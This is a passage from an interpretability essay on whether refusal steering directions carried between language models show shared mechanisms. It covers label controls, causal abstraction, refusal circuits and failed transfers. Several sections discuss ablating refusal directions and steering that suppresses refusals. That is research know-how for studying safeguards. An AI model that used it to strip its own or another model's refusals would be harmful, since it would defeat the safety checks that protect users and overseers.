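An extreme case makes this clear. Replace the source model with a column of labels, containing 1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one. Let μ_H and μ_B be the target's average activations on the two kinds of prompt. With equal numbers of each, and no ridge penalty, regression gives

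W = (μ_H − μ_B) / 2

The "source direction" is 1 − (−1) = 2, so the carried direction is

2W = μ_H − μ_B

This is exactly the target's native direction, and recovery is 100%. But a column of labels has no mechanism for declining requests.

A real model can play the same role if a linear function of its activations separates the two kinds of prompt. Armstrong and colleagues fitted the map and defined the direction on different prompts, but this doesn't answer the objection, because both sets contain the same contrast. The contrast is also prominent in the targets. The main direction of variation in a target's activations on 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, which needs labels only to choose its sign, recovered 92% of the native effect. A map fitted on such prompts would almost certainly learn the contrast.

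One reply is that the models do have something in common, since the difference between harmful and harmless prompts influences refusal in nearly all of them. That is true, but Arditi and colleagues had already found this by testing each model separately. Transfer adds to the evidence only if the map could have failed to produce the right direction. Three designs help:

- **General-purpose maps.** A map fitted on ordinary questions carried about half of the refusal effect. A column of labels would carry none of it, because its value would be the same for every ordinary question. Poppi and colleagues' transfers to the two Flux image generators are a stronger case, since their maps were also fitted on harmless text and carried most of the native effect.
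- **Held-out concepts.** Researchers can fit a map on prompts about some concepts and use it to carry a direction for another. Armstrong and colleagues' test with prompts from other collections doesn't meet this standard, because those prompts still included both harmful and harmless requests.
- **Finer interventions.** A map that only matches two averages can't carry the differences among harmful requests, such as the difference between fraud and violence. Swapping one variable while keeping the others fixed, as in Grant's counting experiments, therefore tests much more of the correspondence.

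Another useful control would be a source that represents the contrast but is known not to use it. If its directions worked as well as those from other sources, successful transfer would be little evidence of how any of the sources work. Mistral is close to such a control.

### Causal abstraction

To say exactly when two networks share a mechanism, we need a definition of what it is for a network to carry out an algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed for mechanistic interpretability, provides one. Let L be a network and H a simpler algorithm. A function τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H abstracts L if

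τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(ᵢ))

for every intervention i under consideration. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result has to give the same state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. On this definition, two networks share a mechanism, at the algorithm's level of detail, if the same algorithm abstracts both.

A standard example uses four objects in two pairs. The task is to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. One algorithm computes B₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and B₂, which is 1 if the second pair matches. It answers 1 if B₁ = B₂ and 0 otherwise.

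Suppose a network reads two circles followed by a square and a star. Then B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, and the answer is 0. We now take the activations that are supposed to hold B₁ from a run in which the first pair didn't match, and copy them into this run. If the network follows the algorithm, it now has B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 0, so its answer should change to 1. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the similarity between the outputs of the network and the algorithm after such interventions.

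Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own set of neurons, so researchers usually rotate the activations before looking for it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) used a learned rotation and reached 100% accuracy for a variable that represents whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal".

More flexible translations can make an unsuitable algorithm fit. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of a circuit with two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches. D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four objects. The circuit outputs D₂ without using D₁.

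We can now replace D₂, without losing information, with a new variable E that is 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. In every normal run E equals B₂, so the recoded circuit appears to compute B₁ and B₂ and compare them. It also passes the intervention test. If the first pair matches and the second doesn't, then D₁ = 1, D₂ = 0 and E = 0. Setting D₁ to 0 while keeping E at 0 forces D₂ to become 1, so the answer changes exactly as the algorithm predicts. But it changes only because the recoding makes the intervention overwrite D₂, which stores the answer. Changing D₁ alone in the original circuit doesn't affect the answer.

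### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general version of this problem. If researchers may use any invertible function to recode each layer's activations, they can align any algorithm for a task with any network, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
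- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions suggest why the result holds. The activations identify the input, so a flexible enough function can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from them. For each possible answer, there are also activations that make the network produce it, so the function can convert each intervention into activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The theorem covers interventions that use values the algorithm and network can produce from inputs. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in philosophy decades earlier, arguing that simple definitions of computation would let almost any physical system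 count as running almost any program.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers could find it by training on limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained maps of different complexity on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence about two people with the right name, and the algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the two largest models could do the task, but with a non-linear map, even untrained models of every size reached perfect accuracy on the swaps.

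These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. If a model that can't do the task gives the right answers after a swap, the map must be supplying much of the computation. In a further test, accuracy was low when the map was evaluated on names that weren't in its training data. Testing a map on new kinds of input can therefore reveal that it has learned the task's examples instead of the network's algorithm.

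Restricting the map to rotations and other linear functions makes the result depend more on the network. In the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy with a linear map roughly followed the model's own ability during training and was nearly perfect only at the end. A linear map also can't perform the recoding in the two-pair example, because whether D₁ equals D₂ isn't a linear function of the two variables. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the restriction doesn't make the result depend only on the network.

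A linear map may miss a variable that a model stores in a non-linear form. Researchers have found such variables in small recurrent networks, although in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no example in a pretrained large language model. Requiring a linear map keeps alignment from being trivial, as it is with unrestricted maps, but makes the result depend on an assumption about how the network stores information.

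Researchers face the same choice of which maps to allow when they compare two models. If they allowed every invertible map, any two models that met the assumptions would share every algorithm for the task. Researchers usually carry steering directions with linear maps fitted to match activations instead of behaviour, which makes a trivial success less likely. But the map from the column of labels was also linear, so they need to restrict the data used to fit the map as well as the map itself.

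### Shared variables and shared circuits

Even a transfer that avoids all these problems is evidence about a variable and its effect, not about the circuit that produces the effect. The source model supplies only a vector, and the target model's own later layers turn that vector into the effect.

Cheng and colleagues traced this later part for refusal in three chat models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They compared each model's activations with and without steering and ranked the connections between components by how much each contributed to the change in the answer. About 10% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the steering effect.

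In the Gemma and Llama models, Cheng and colleagues then compared three refusal vectors made by different methods. One was the usual difference of averages, and the other two were trained. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but they acted through almost the same circuit. At least about 90% of the connections in a smaller circuit for one vector were also in a larger circuit for another. Each vector kept most of its effect when confined to another vector's circuit, while random circuits of twice the size preserved less than 10% of the effect.

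These comparisons were all within a single model, at the same layer. They suggest that a carried direction would act through much the same circuit as the target's native direction, whether the source declines requests through a similar circuit, a different one, or hardly at all. To test whether the two models work the same way, researchers would therefore need to compare the target's circuit with the source's, as well as comparing the circuits for the carried and native directions in the target.

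Cheng and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of mechanisms across three models. An attention head computes which tokens to read from and what information to take from them. When they froze the choice of tokens at its unsteered values, steering lost only 9% of its effect on average, with losses of 3% to 15% across the models and tests. Freezing the information taken from the tokens removed 64% of the effect. The three models behaved alike in this respect.

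The models differed more in how they used their MLPs, the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. Blocking the vector's direct effect on the MLPs weakened the suppression of refusals by 23% in Gemma, 33% in Qwen and 76% in Llama. Armstrong and colleagues successfully transferred refusal directions among these three families, though some of the models were different. Good transfer therefore seems compatible with noticeable differences in how the direction produces the answer.

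The route also depends on where researchers intervene. Cheng and colleagues added vectors to the residual stream and tested only one layer per model. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studies steering attention queries, which help determine which tokens a head reads from. This kind of steering works by redirecting attention.

Sun and Toneva compare models' mechanisms without carrying a direction from one to another or naming an algorithm. They treat two algorithmic descriptions as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they create variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit for the task. They check whether a model's representations are closer to its own variant's than to the other model's. The score is 0 if the model's own variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer only half the time.

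Small transformers that sort a list by different procedures had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another, but only 0.01 to transformers that count. GPT-2 and Pythia models completing a sentence with the right name had an average similarity of 0.13 to each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier evidence that the families use different circuits. But the method still compares representations, and researchers must know which components belong to the circuit to use it. A useful next test would be to carry an intervention on the names from GPT-2 into Pythia. If it worked, the two families would share a variable despite their different circuits.

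### More than one circuit in the same model

Comparing circuits is harder if a single model has several for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete the sentence about two people. After finding one, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common. Each completed every sentence correctly with all the model's other connections set to zero.

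Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found in this way is one of many valid ways to perform the task. It is less clear whether GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy was 46%, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's connections were still in place. Either these 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. A search over more than 30,000 connections may also find circuits that the model could use but usually doesn't.

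Low overlap between circuits from two models is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. Researchers should compare it with the overlap between separate circuits from the same model, which was 4% in this case.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found similar alternatives among much smaller groups of neurons. The models answered questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question about the main character. This often changed the preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba", while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

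Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For some questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions for a Qwen model, 7 of 10 for a Llama model and 7 of 8 for a Gemma model. It was more common when the model only slightly favored the correct answer. Two interventions can therefore have the same effect through different neurons, even within one model.

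Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that an effect can extend to new prompts without depending on their content. Setting 12 neurons to zero lowered a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, and a group chosen using one set of questions had nearly the same effect on another set. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The activations hardly varied between questions, so the model seems to rely on a roughly constant signal from these neurons rather than on information about a particular city.

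### What a failed transfer shows

A failed transfer is even harder to interpret than a successful one, because any step could have caused the failure. For example, refusal directions barely transferred when the map between the models was fitted only on mathematics problems, but they transferred fully between the same models when the map was fitted on better data. Someone who had tried only the first map might have concluded that the models refuse requests in different ways.

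Partial failures can also come from the method. Armstrong and colleagues first tested ablation by estimating a direction at one layer and removing it at every layer. When they fitted a separate map at each layer and compared the results with native directions found in the same way, recovery rose from about 80% to 101%.

Before treating a failure as evidence of different mechanisms, researchers should check that:

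- the native direction works in the target at the same layer and strength;
- the map predicts the target's activations on the prompts that define the direction;
- other directions can be carried successfully through the same map;
- the failure persists at other layers and strengths.

The cow classifiers can pass the most important of these checks. Suppose we fit the map on photographs in which cows and pastures vary separately. The direction (2, 0) changes A's answer but has no effect when carried into B. The direction (0, 2) has no effect in A but changes B's answer when carried over. The map therefore works, so the failure of (2, 0) shows that B doesn't use the cow variable as A does.

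Grant's failed swaps between recurrent networks and transformers come close to this standard, because the same method worked between recurrent networks. But even a convincing failure is evidence only about the variable and layer tested. A and B could have identical earlier layers that recognise cows and pastures, and differ only in the last step.
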